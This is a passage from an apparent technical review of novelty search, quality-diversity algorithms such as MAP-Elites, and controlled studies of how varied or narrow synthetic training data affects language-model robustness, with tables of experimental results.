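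Deception, which the reweighting models leave out, occurs when following the fitness function leads a search away from the steps needed to reach its goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, so to get free you first have to push them together, which looks like moving backwards.

In these experiments, a problem counts as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. By this definition, researchers can't tell whether a problem is deceptive from the score alone and have to run the search to find out.

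### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze within a fixed time. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that indicated the rough direction of the goal. They used an existing algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

In the fitness version, a robot's score was a constant minus its distance from the goal at the end of the trial. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. A robot stuck in one scored well and could outscore a robot that had started on the longer route to the goal. To solve the hard maze, the search had to pass through behaviors with much lower scores than in the medium maze.

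The other version used novelty search, which rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. After each trial, the program records the robot's final position, x, and compares it with the positions of the other robots in the current population and with an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. The robot's novelty is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors in this combined set:

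`novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)`

Here μ₁ to μ_k are the neighbors' positions, and dist is the squared straight-line distance. A robot that stops in a crowded corner gets a novelty close to zero. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the robot joins the archive, so later robots get little novelty for stopping in the same place. The most novel robots become the parents of new ones. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can end the search.

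As a control, the team also ran NEAT with random scores. The table shows how many of 40 runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 39 | 3 | 4 |

(The paper later gives four successes for fitness search on the hard maze.) On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and fitness search 56,334. Selecting by fitness nearly doubled the success rate of random selection there, but did no better than chance on the hard maze.

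Novelty search also produced more varied behavior than fitness search. In typical runs, the robots' final positions clustered densely around the dead ends under fitness search but were spread much more evenly through the maze under novelty search. NEAT already protects variety in the networks' structure by making similar networks share their fitness, but this did not preserve enough variety in the robots' behavior under fitness search. Varied training data might likewise fail to produce varied behavior in a language model.

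Novelty search also outperformed fitness search outside mazes. In a second experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. The best walkers from 50 runs of novelty search traveled 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for fitness search.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes another case of deception, from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. Users arrived at a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When researchers made the same skull the target, 20 automated attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it. A short route to the skull existed, but selecting for similarity to the skull didn't find it. The comparison doesn't show that people reach goals better without having them, because the users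 hadn't set out to make a skull, and it is much easier to find some interesting picture than one particular picture.

### MAP-Elites: keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search makes no attempt to improve a solution once it has found one. A quality-diversity algorithm does both jobs by keeping the best solution found in each of many behavioral categories. The best-known example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The user supplies a fitness function, a category function that assigns every solution to a cell in a grid, and a way of making random changes (mutation). The algorithm then works as follows:

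1. Generate some random solutions and put each one in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the fittest.
2. Choose a filled cell at random, with equal probability, and make a mutated copy of its solution.
3. Compute the copy's fitness and category.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a less fit solution, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

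The filled cells form the archive. A new solution competes only with the solution already in its cell, so a mediocre solution of a rare kind survives no matter how well other kinds score.

A small example with training instructions shows the difference this makes. Suppose the grid has three topics (math, code and advice) and two levels of difficulty (one step or several), which gives six cells. Each instruction has an invented fitness score, from 0 to 100, for how useful it is for training. The archive starts with two one-step instructions: "What is 15% of 80?" (math, 60) and "How can I spend less on food?" (advice, 40). A language model mutates instructions by rewriting them.

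| Round | Instruction chosen | Rewritten instruction | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Percentage | Find the price of an $80 coat after two discounts | Math, several steps | 75 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Food | Plan a week of dinners for four on $60 | Advice, several steps | 35 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | Coat | Find the price of an $80 lamp after two discounts | Math, several steps | 70 | Discarded, since the coat has 75 |
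| 4 | Dinners | Write a program that finds the cheapest week of dinners | Code, several steps | 55 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | Program | Find the cheapest mix of rice and beans with enough protein | Math, several steps | 85 | Replaces the coat |

After five rounds, the archive holds five instructions on three topics, and the best one scores 85. If the developer instead keeps only the overall best instruction, the food question disappears at the start because the percentage question outscores it. The coat problem then replaces the percentage question, and the lamp problem fails to replace the coat problem. The developer ends up with one instruction, which scores 75. The search never reaches the rice-and-beans problem, because the path to it starts from the discarded food question and passes through an instruction that scores only 35.

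That detour is worthwhile because of the scores invented for this example. If rewriting the coat problem could have led directly to a score of 85, keeping only the best would probably have been quicker, because every attempt would have gone into improving the leading math problem.

In Mouret and Clune's own test, the detours did lead to better solutions. They evolved small neural networks to judge whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a certain kind of pattern, and sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than a conventional evolutionary algorithm and also found better top solutions, although the conventional algorithm was designed to find only the best one. Four randomly chosen solutions often had ancestors in distant parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune describe the paper as an early draft with preliminary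 data, and they already considered the task deceptive, so it probably favored their method.

Developers have since used the algorithm with language models. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from LORIA, the French laboratory where one of the algorithm's inventors works, lists Meta's search for adversarial prompts for Llama 3 and Google's AlphaEvolve, which looks for new mathematical results. SPARQ and DéjàQ apply quality-diversity search to synthetic math problems.

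### Repertoires for damaged robots

The clearest evidence that a varied repertoire can make a system more robust comes from *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014). The researchers used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot many ways of walking, then damaged the robot and let it search them for one that still worked.

Each gait was categorized by the share of time that each of the robot's six legs touched the ground, rounded to one of five values. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible categories. Fitness was walking speed. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the archive held about 13,000 gaits. All the trials simulated an undamaged robot.

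The physical robot treats the simulated speeds as uncertain predictions. It first tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it actually walks. It then corrects the prediction for that gait and for similar ones, so one failure can rule out a whole group of gaits that rely on a broken leg. It chooses the next gait by balancing high predicted speed against uncertainty, and stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

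The table compares the median speed after this search with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

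Across the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. It didn't need to diagnose the damage, and the team hadn't prepared a plan for each kind.

Cully and colleagues also tested which part of the method contributed most, using a simulated robot with one leg removed. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 meters per second, and choosing gaits from the archive at random reached 0.21. Two standard learning methods that searched the 36 control settings directly, without the archive, reached only 0.04 and 0.02, too slow to really count as walking. The archive therefore contributed much more than the method used to search it.

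That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the methods without an archive also lacked the benefit of 40 million simulated trials. A better control would have been an archive of thousands of similar fast gaits, which none of the five tested variants had. Variety would plausibly help, though, because if every stored gait put weight on the missing leg, the robot would have had nothing useful to try.

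The method is also limited by what is in the archive. Cully and colleagues repeated the experiment with an eight-jointed robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, and tested 14 kinds of damage. The arm succeeded in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two, because the movements that would have worked were not in the archive. They mainly blame their choice of categories, which recorded where the gripper ended up but not how the arm got there.

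The robot can also try several behaviors and measure which one works, which language models often can't do. When a user takes the first answer, a wide repertoire of answers may be of little use. A coding agent that can run tests on several attempts is much closer to the robot. Pass@k measures part of this ability, whether any of k attempts succeeds, but it is normally computed on ordinary benchmark problems and not after damage comparable to a broken leg.

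### When searching for variety fails

Novelty search depends on the environment to limit what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space. A robot could then easily be novel by stopping at a slightly different spot outside the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. An instruction generator rewarded only for novelty would face a similar problem, because it could write an unlimited number of new but useless instructions.

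Novelty search is not very sensitive to the number of measurements used to describe behavior. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial instead of once, it still solved the enclosed maze without a significant loss of speed. It also worked when they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots in a square as identical, although it took about three times as many trials. But when they described each robot only by its fitness, success fell to 11 of 40 runs. Fitness does not distinguish a robot in a dead end from one on the right path if both are equally far from the goal.

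The choice of categories is therefore a serious weakness of these methods. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) found in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* that the performance of quality-diversity algorithms depends on how closely the categories relate to the measure of quality. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* found that, in a difficult maze, algorithms using categories unrelated to quality missed the best solutions when the problem was deceptive enough. Using several sets of categories at once helped. Similarly, someone who sorts instructions by topic might keep every topic but lose the variety of reasoning that a hard problem requires.

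Searching for novelty also has a disadvantage when the score is a good guide. Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, point out that once novelty search has found the exit of a maze, a slightly faster route to the same exit is no longer novel, so the method is bad at refining its discoveries. Their algorithm devotes more of the population to novelty when the score stops improving and less when it rises. Tsompanas, Bull and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty Search Employed into the Development of Cancer Treatment Simulations*, tried fixed mixtures of novelty and fitness on a simulated tumor treatment. Some mixtures led in the first few generations, but selection by fitness alone was ahead after ten. The test was very small, with 20 candidates per generation and three starting populations.

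### Selecting on many objectives in random order

Another response to deception is to use more objectives. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) splits one objective into many and chooses parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, lexicase selection puts the objectives in a new random order. It keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first objective, then those among them with the best score on the second, and so on until one candidate remains or the objectives run out.

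Suppose three specialist models each score 90 on one of math, code and chat, and 50 on the other two, while a fourth model scores 70 on all three. Selection by average always picks the fourth model. Lexicase selection picks each specialist a third of the time and never picks the fourth model, because it isn't the best at anything. With finely graded scores, ties are rare, so the first objective considered almost always decides, and the method closely resembles the random choice between rewards that Falahati and colleagues analyzed. With pass/fail questions, ties are common, and a candidate that solves a rare combination of questions can be selected.

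Boldi and colleagues compared this method with MAP-Elites on two main tasks, with ten runs per setting and the same number of trials for each method. The first was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares visited before the first mistake. The task is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete tour. The researchers split the score by region of the board into 4, 16 or 64 objectives, with one square per objective in the last case. MAP-Elites sorted the tours by the knight's final square. With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites.

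The second task was a deceptive maze, with the robot's progress towards the goal scored separately in each region. Search with a single objective remained stuck. MAP-Elites and all the versions with several objectives reached the goal, and lexicase selection reached it faster. Splitting the score by time instead of region worked about as well.

They also used a version of the maze without deception, where the aim was to reach as many places as possible with little energy. The abstract's claim that quality-diversity methods generally explored better conflicts with the results for this maze, where lexicase selection with 64 objectives beat MAP-Elites on the QD-score, the sum of the scores of all solutions in the archive. How well lexicase selection explored depended on how they split the objective.

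These results show that a search can escape deception without measuring diversity directly. But splitting a score by place requires much the same knowledge as sorting robots by place, so the problem of choosing good categories partly becomes one of choosing good objectives. Feiden and Garcke (2023) found MAP-Elites well suited to deceptive rewards, and found that the QD-score is a poor predictor of whether a method will solve a maze.

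Lexicase selection would be easy to try for benchmark-guided selection, because developers usually already have separate scores for many tests. However, it would miss anything those tests don't measure.

### Whether searches over training data are deceptive

A developer who accepts only changes to the data that raise the benchmark score gets stuck if no single permitted change raises it, even though a better dataset is several changes away. The search is deceptive in this sense only if the intermediate datasets that lead to the better one score no higher than the current one.

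Suppose a model scores 60 on a math benchmark. Adding training examples in which it uses a calculator lowers the score to 57, because the model formats its calculator requests incorrectly. Adding only lessons on the format gives 59, because they take up space in the training data without improving the model's math. Adding both gives 66. A developer who tests one change at a time rejects both and never finds the combination that works. The developer would find it by testing both together, so deception depends on how large a change is allowed at once as well as on the score.

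An experiment could look for this directly. It would start with two datasets, one better than the other, that differ by, say, four separate changes, and train models on every combination of those changes. That requires 16 datasets, which cover all 24 orders in which a developer could make the changes. If the score falls at some point in every order, a search that makes only these changes, one at a time, and rejects any fall can't reach the better dataset. The falls would have to be larger than the noise, so the experiment would need repeated training runs and a test with many more problems than HumanEval.

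The next step would be to compare whole searches, as the maze experiments did. One search would keep only datasets that raise the score, another would also keep lower-scoring datasets of different kinds, and a third would select datasets at random. The researchers would give each search the same number of training runs and repeat it several times. Including the random search would show whether the benchmark is misleading or just not very informative.

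A drop in the score does not by itself show that a change is a step towards better data. Scores fell when Zeng and colleagues optimized their rewriting prompt for too long and when Hui and colleagues trained on very hard third-round instructions, but nothing suggests that either was such a step.

The maze experiments don't settle the question for language models, because Lehman and Stanley built their mazes to contain misleading dead ends. Training data also differs from a maze in ways that could make deception less common. A developer can add new examples while keeping the old ones, whereas a robot can finish in only one place. A language model can also change an instruction substantially in one rewrite, which may let the search skip a low-scoring region. But if the dataset's size is fixed, every added example displaces another, and skills that are useful only in combination could cause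 the same kind of dip in score as in the calculator example.

Even if searches over training data turn out to be deceptive, novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms would take a lot of computation to apply. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze, and building the six-legged robot's archive took 40 million. If each trial means fine-tuning a model, a developer can run only a tiny fraction of that number. Quality-diversity search is much more practical when it searches over individual instructions and the score takes little computation, but that score may be a poor guide to how well the trained model performs.

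## Controlled experiments with varied and narrow synthetic data

Several teams have trained copies of the same language model on more and less varied synthetic data and compared the results. These experiments mostly test the second step of the argument, that more varied data makes a model more robust. The researchers usually set the variety directly instead of selecting data by benchmark score, so the results suggest what a loss of variety would do, but not whether benchmark-guided selection causes that loss. The tests cover math, code and language tasks, so the effect on safe behavior would have to be tested separately, with varied safety data.

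The effect depends heavily on whether the test resembles the training data. An in-distribution test does, such as one made of unused problems from the same collection. Performance on an out-of-distribution test, which differs from the training data, gives a rough idea of how well a model handles new situations.

### How many kinds of task a model needs

Toy tasks allow the tightest control. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models from scratch to apply rewriting rules to strings of letters. Given the rule "ca → po" and the string "abcade", the model should return "abpode". Each rule counts as one instruction. The training set always held a million examples, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. They tested the models only on rules the models had never seen.

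Models never learned to apply new rules when trained on fewer than 300, even with thousands of examples per rule, but always did when trained on 1,000 or more. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) also reports a lower limit of 300.

The rules also had to differ in kind for the models to generalize. Some models trained only on rules built from repeated letters (aaabbbccc), others only on repeated patterns (abcabc) or mirrored ones (abccbaabc). Each could apply new rules of its own kind, but scored zero on less restricted rules. Combining the first two kinds didn't help, but combining all three did, as long as there were more than 500 rules. A developer who tested each model only on the kind of rule it had trained on would have missed this failure.

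Zhang and colleagues also made the training sets uneven, so that a few rules supplied most of the examples. Selection has the same effect on a pool before it removes any type of example completely. With 1,000 rules, accuracy on new rules fell steeply once the set became too uneven, but with 10,000 or 100,000 rules it hardly fell. If language models behave similarly, a developer with many more task types than needed could lose many of them without harm before performance on new tasks dropped suddenly.

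The threshold is probably specific to this task, but the general pattern held when the team fine-tuned Llama 2, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement. When trained on few different instructions, the model succeeded only when the word was missing from the sentence, so the right answer was to leave the sentence unchanged.

Reinforcement learning gives similar results on more realistic problems. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each a program that generates one type of problem and checks the answers. On 50 other environments, all four models consistently did better when trained on more environments. *InternBootcamp* (2025) reports nearly linear gains from 8 to 512 tasks, though on the project's own test.

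*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compares training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments with training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The synthetic set led to better results on math tests outside the training domain and a higher pass@10 on code. This is weaker evidence about variety because the two sets also differ in source.

### Which differences between examples matter

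Ordinary text isn't made of rules that are easy to count, so researchers have to decide which differences to measure. In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, an early large study, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) looked at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They had GPT-4o write textbook-style passages on topics drawn from Wikipedia, mixed these with 34 billion tokens (pieces of words) of real text, and trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the mixture.

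The team varied the number of topics (100,000 or 300,000) and the number of passages per topic (10, 20 or 30), but kept the synthetic text's total weight in training the same. To measure diversity, they had a language model sort ten random passages into clusters, then divided the number of clusters by the number of passages per cluster. They averaged this score over 5,000 draws. For example, five clusters of two passages score 2.5, and two clusters of five score 0.4.

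Data with more topics generally scored higher for diversity. As the number of passages per topic increased, the score rose at first, then leveled off or fell. Average accuracy on eight standard tests followed much the same pattern, both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. Prompts that asked for several styles and different target readers gave better results still. The team also trained models on two versions of Cosmopedia, a public synthetic dataset. The second version used better-optimized prompts but was less diverse by this measure, and the models trained on it did worse.

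For the smaller model, accuracy generally rose as the weight of synthetic text increased to 20 billion tokens, but dropped markedly above 34 billion. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to redundancy. They had only 12.9 billion distinct synthetic tokens, so the model saw the same passages more than once, which may explain part of the drop.

The study can't fully separate the effects of diversity and quality, because a new prompt changes what the text says as well as how varied it is. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) controlled for this better in *Prismatic Synthesis*. For each of two tasks, math and judging whether one sentence follows from another, they used a single model to generate a pool of 1.5 million examples. They then drew subsets of fixed sizes but different diversity, fine-tuned a model on each, and tested it on seven out-of-distribution benchmarks per task. This took more than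 300 training runs.

Their diversity measure, G-Vendi, compares the effects of examples on a model instead of comparing their texts. For a problem x with answer y, a small fixed model supplies the gradient

`g(x, y) = −∇ log P(y | x) / ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖`

Training on the example would move the model's parameters in this direction, with the sign reversed. G-Vendi compresses each example's direction to 1,024 numbers and takes the Vendi Score of the results. Two word problems about trains and bakeries can look different and still move the parameters in nearly the same direction if the same method solves both.

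G-Vendi had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with out-of-distribution performance on both tasks. An ordinary Vendi Score, computed from text embeddings, had correlations of 0.75 on math and 0.84 on sentence pairs. A diverse set of 10,000 math examples often produced better results than a less diverse set of 100,000.

On in-distribution math tests, dataset size mattered more than diversity. Very low diversity lowered the score, but above a certain level, more diversity didn't necessarily raise it. A developer who selected datasets by these tests alone would have had little reason to prefer a highly diverse set to a moderately diverse one.

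Jung and colleagues then built two sets of 100,000 math problems to separate variety of reasoning from variety of topic. A language model generated the first set from 10,000 seed problems and only 100 personas, which are short descriptions of a person that steer the problem's story. The second set used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 training examples, models trained on the first set scored 54.8 on out-of-distribution tests, compared with 38.2 for the second. With 50,000 examples, the scores were 63.5 and 42.1. The embedding-based Vendi Score incorrectly rated the second set as more diverse. These results are a problem for Evol-Instruct, whose 175 original seeds are closer in number to the second set's 100 than to the first set's 10,000.

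Using more seed problems can also improve performance on familiar tests. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes synthetic versions of GSM8K generated from different numbers of seed problems. The measured diversity of these sets correlated with the performance of the models trained on them.

Varying the wording of training prompts can make a model less sensitive to how instructions are phrased. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the scores of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models could rise or fall by up to 15 percentage points when the same question came with differently phrased instructions. Training in which 75% of prompts had varied phrasing roughly halved this sensitivity. The underlying problems stayed the same, so there is no reason to expect this training to improve reasoning.

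Jung and colleagues also used gradients to generate data. Their method sorts existing examples into clusters, has a language model write new examples, and keeps only those that fall into the sparsest clusters. Simple generation and generation with personas both stopped improving the trained model between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, while the gradient method still brought gains at a million. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.3% on seven math benchmarks, against 72.8% for a well-known model trained on solutions from a much larger one. A benchmark-guided search would have kept this change to the data, even though it was meant to increase diversity.

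### SPARQ: searching for difficult and varied problems

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) got a less favorable result from quality-diversity search in *SPARQ*. They started with 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The student model, Google's open Gemma-2-9B, scored 38% on the MATH test after fine-tuning on these problems. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family read existing problems and wrote new ones, each with an intended solution.

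The student then attempted each new problem 16 times. Its solve rate is the share of attempts that reach the intended final answer, and the problem's quality is

`quality = 1 − solve rate if 0.1 ≤ solve rate ≤ 0.9, otherwise 0`

A problem that the student solves in 4 of 16 attempts has a quality of 0.75. One that it always or never solves has a quality of 0. The final training set pairs each problem with nonzero quality with the student's successful attempts.

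For diversity, a language model labeled each problem with up to three of the 100 most common skills, such as algebra or the pigeonhole principle. The combination of skills is the problem's category. The team compared four ways of generating data:

| Variant | Problems available for rewriting | Choice of the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Static uniform | Seed problems only | Any problem, at random |
| Static diverse | Seed problems only | A skill combination at random, then a problem from it |
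| Dynamic uniform | The highest-quality problems so far | Any problem, at random |
| Dynamic diverse | The highest-quality problems so far for each skill combination | A skill combination at random, then a problem from it |

The last variant is close to MAP-Elites, except that each category can hold several problems. Each variant generated 320,000 problems, and removing those the student never solved left about 80,000.

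Dynamic diverse generation produced the most varied data. Its usable problems covered about 3,000 skill combinations, against 2,000 for static uniform generation. But the model trained on its data scored 44% on the MATH test, compared with 47% for static uniform data. Static uniform generation, the simplest method, also did best on AIME, a harder competition used as the out-of-distribution test. A version of dynamic diverse generation meant to increase diversity further, by allowing unlimited skills and choosing combinations with as little overlap as possible, gave 43% on MATH.

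Part of the explanation is that a flaw in the quality score led the search to favor some problems with wrong intended answers. The student usually solves such a problem correctly, so its answer doesn't match the intended one, but it sometimes makes the same mistake. The measured solve rate is then low but not zero, which the formula treats as high quality.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find a quadratic polynomial with real coefficients, a root of −2i and a constant term of 5. A correct answer is (5/4)x² + 5. The intended solution adds 5 to x² + 4 to get x² + 9, which has neither the right root nor the right constant term. The student matched this answer in 2 of 16 attempts, so the problem received a quality score of 0.875, the highest possible with 16 attempts.

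Havrilla and colleagues used a stronger model to check 1,000 generated problems and found that those with lower solve rates were more likely to be invalid. A dynamic search puts invalid problems into its working set and rewrites them, which probably produces more invalid problems, while the static variants always return to the original human-written problems. Havrilla and colleagues also tried to identify invalid problems by scoring the quality of their rewrites, but rewrites of valid and invalid problems had almost the same distribution of scores.

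Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because static diverse generation also scored lower than static uniform generation, although it rewrote only seed problems. Choosing skill combinations with equal probability gives rare ones more weight than they have in MATH, which may suit the MATH test poorly. Every variant also generated the same number of problems, but a larger share were usable under static uniform generation. In a repeat with only 700 seed problems and 10,000 generated ones, the gap shrank to 40% against 39%.

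In a second experiment, Havrilla and colleagues kept the generation method the same for every training set. They took the problems from static uniform generation, kept one correct solution for each, and chose training sets of equal size by different rules. With 32,768 examples, pass@96 on AIME was 25% for a set chosen to cover the widest range of skills and 19% for a random set. The advantage was unclear below 16 samples per problem and grew with more samples. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a six-point gain on one year's set would be about two more problems solved.

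On MATH, choosing problems for diversity alone did no better than choosing at random, while choosing for quality did better. Choosing for both did best on nearly all the comparisons, scoring 45.5% on MATH and about the same as the diverse set on AIME. Hard problems helped even though some were invalid. Diversity was therefore useful when the team applied it to a fixed pool of problems, but seeking it during generation also changed which problems were in the pool.

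### DéjàQ: evolving problems during training

SPARQ generates its data once, before training, whereas Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DéjàQ*, let the problems change as the model learned. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems kept in a MAP-Elites archive, sorted by setting, such as professional life or recreation. A problem's fitness is p(1 − p), where p is the current model's chance of solving it, so fitness is highest when the model succeeds half the time. The quadratic problem with a solve rate of 0.125 would get 0.11 out of a maximum of 0.25, so this score rewards suspiciously hard problems less than SPARQ's does.

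The model being trained also rewrites the problems in three ways. In one of the paper's examples, a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across, so it needs 2,048 minutes to cover the whole city. Changing the setting replaces the city with an experimental field and keeps the answer. Adding a distractor inserts a sentence about fog creeping over rooftops. A symbolic change alters the math, for example by making the fog slow down steadily as it crosses the city, and requires a new answer.

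Two control runs used no rewritten problems. One drew at random from templates for the original problems. The other, called resampling, used the same evolutionary procedure and fitness but could add only more problems from those templates. The table gives accuracy in percent with 95% confidence intervals. The P1 and P2 tests add one and two clauses, respectively, to the familiar kind of problem. The last two columns are out-of-distribution math tests, one written by GPT-5.

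| Training | Familiar problems | P1 | P2 | MATH-500 | GPT-5 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 88.0 ± 0.9 | 77.4 ± 1.2 | 62.6 ± 1.9 | 68.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 3.0 |
| Random templates | 85.4 ± 1.0 | 63.4 ± 1.3 | 51.6 ± 2.0 | 62.6 ± 4.2 | 81.6 ± 3.4 |
| Resampling | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 64.2 ± 1.3 | 46.4 ± 2.0 | 63.2 ± 4.2 | 79.6 ± 3.5 |
| DéjàQ, settings only | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 84.1 ± 1.0 | 64.4 ± 1.9 | 67.4 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 3.0 |
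| DéjàQ, all changes | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.0 | 65.5 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 4.0 | 89.0 ± 2.7 |

Resampling barely changed accuracy on familiar problems, but lowered it by 13 points on P1 and by 16 on P2. A developer who tested only familiar problems would have missed this drop. We would expect the same kind of damage if the argument about selection is correct, but the cause here was narrow data, not selection by benchmark score.

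The full method avoided that damage and did clearly better than the base model on P1. On the two out-of-distribution tests, it gained only 1.6 and 2.4 points over the base model. The confidence intervals overlap, so these figures don't establish a real difference, though a question-by-question comparison might detect one. The full method clearly outperformed both control runs on the GPT-5 test. Changing only the settings brought no out-of-distribution gain, which fits Jung and colleagues' finding about personas.

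The experiment doesn't show that the archive's diversity caused the improvement, because the rewritten problems were also new and sometimes harder. A run with the same rewriting but no categories would have been a useful control.

DéjàQ also produced invalid problems. Röpke and colleagues simulated the evolution of the archive while holding the model fixed, and used GPT-5-mini to check the answers. With all three kinds of change, 43.7% of the problems were invalid when the base model rewrote them and 36.6% when the trained model did. Problems with high fitness were more likely to be valid for the base model but less likely for the trained model, perhaps because it is harder for a stronger model to write valid problems that still challenge it. Selecting problems by fitness can therefore help filter out invalid ones early in training but favor them later.

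### Varied solutions and varied models

Most of these studies measure the variety of the data and the accuracy of the model, but not the variety of the model's behavior. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) is an exception. Fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on deliberately diverse examples raised a measure of its answers' semantic diversity from 16.3 to 33.7, with no loss of quality.

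In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) tried to preserve different ways of solving the same problem. Their task was to turn questions into database queries, which often have several correct forms. They used MAP-Elites to collect correct queries from a 4-billion-parameter base model in an archive sorted by approach and structure. They then trained the model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, while rewarding it for reproducing queries from the archive. The archive had a weight of only 5% in the training objective.

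To measure variety, they counted the distinct correct strategies among 128 answers to each question. They also tested two variants. One replayed ordinary samples from the base model instead of the archive, and the other trained on the archive, then used GRPO without replay. All three methods used questions from BIRD, which was also the in-distribution test.

| Training method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) | Correct strategies per question |
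|---|---|---|---|
| Archive replay during GRPO | 52.5 | 74.8 | 9.1 |
| Replay of ordinary samples | 51.7 | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| Archive first, then GRPO | 56.9 | 68.5 | 3.0 |

The narrowest model had the best pass@1, so a developer selecting on that score would have chosen it and lost two-thirds of the strategies. Selecting on pass@128 would have favored ordinary replay. Neither score was highest for the model with the most varied solutions.

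The variety had some practical value. On Spider, a test with databases the model had not trained on, archive replay scored 78.6% at pass@1 and 93.2% at pass@128. The best scores among four competing training methods were 76.2% and 86.9%, although at least one of those methods had beaten archive replay at pass@1 on BIRD. Another test used questions with two valid readings, such as whether "employees of a department" includes former employees. With 128 answers per question, archive replay covered both readings for 27.0% of the questions, compared with 4.2% for standard GRPO and 37.0% for the untrained base model, so training still lost some of the original range.

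The model also improved on MATH-500, from 28.3% to 35.5%, without training on math. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay may protect against forgetting. That benefit would come from rehearsing old answers, not necessarily from keeping them varied. They tested only one base model and trained it on only one kind of task.

Another approach spreads variety over several models. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) combined the parameters of related models to create new ones, while a larger model wrote new tasks to test them. The search used no benchmark and favored models that solved different tasks from higher-scoring models. The team then selected three or eight models and measured their coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one of them answered correctly.

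Eight models found this way averaged 69.0% coverage. Two other quality-diversity searches, which did optimize on benchmark-specific data, reached 66.5% and 65.4%. With three models, the lead over the better of the two was only 0.6 points. This is the most direct comparison here between searching with and without benchmark data, but all three methods searched for diversity, so it doesn't show what a search for a single top-scoring model would have lost.

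Coverage also overstates the benefit of a varied group, because a user needs one answer and may not know which model is right. The evolved group's coverage was 2.0 points higher than that of one model sampled eight times, averaged over four model families. Nearly all of that gain came from one family, and the average for the other three was about 0.4 points. When Dai and colleagues picked a single answer from each group's responses, the evolved group's average advantage was about one point.

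### When a benchmark would favor the narrower data

Variety seems to help most when it matches the way the test differs from the training data. Varied phrasing made models less sensitive to phrasing, and new story settings helped with familiar arithmetic. Variety in reasoning, skills or types of task helped more with unfamiliar problems. A dataset can therefore look diverse by one measure and still leave a model unprepared for tests that differ in other ways.

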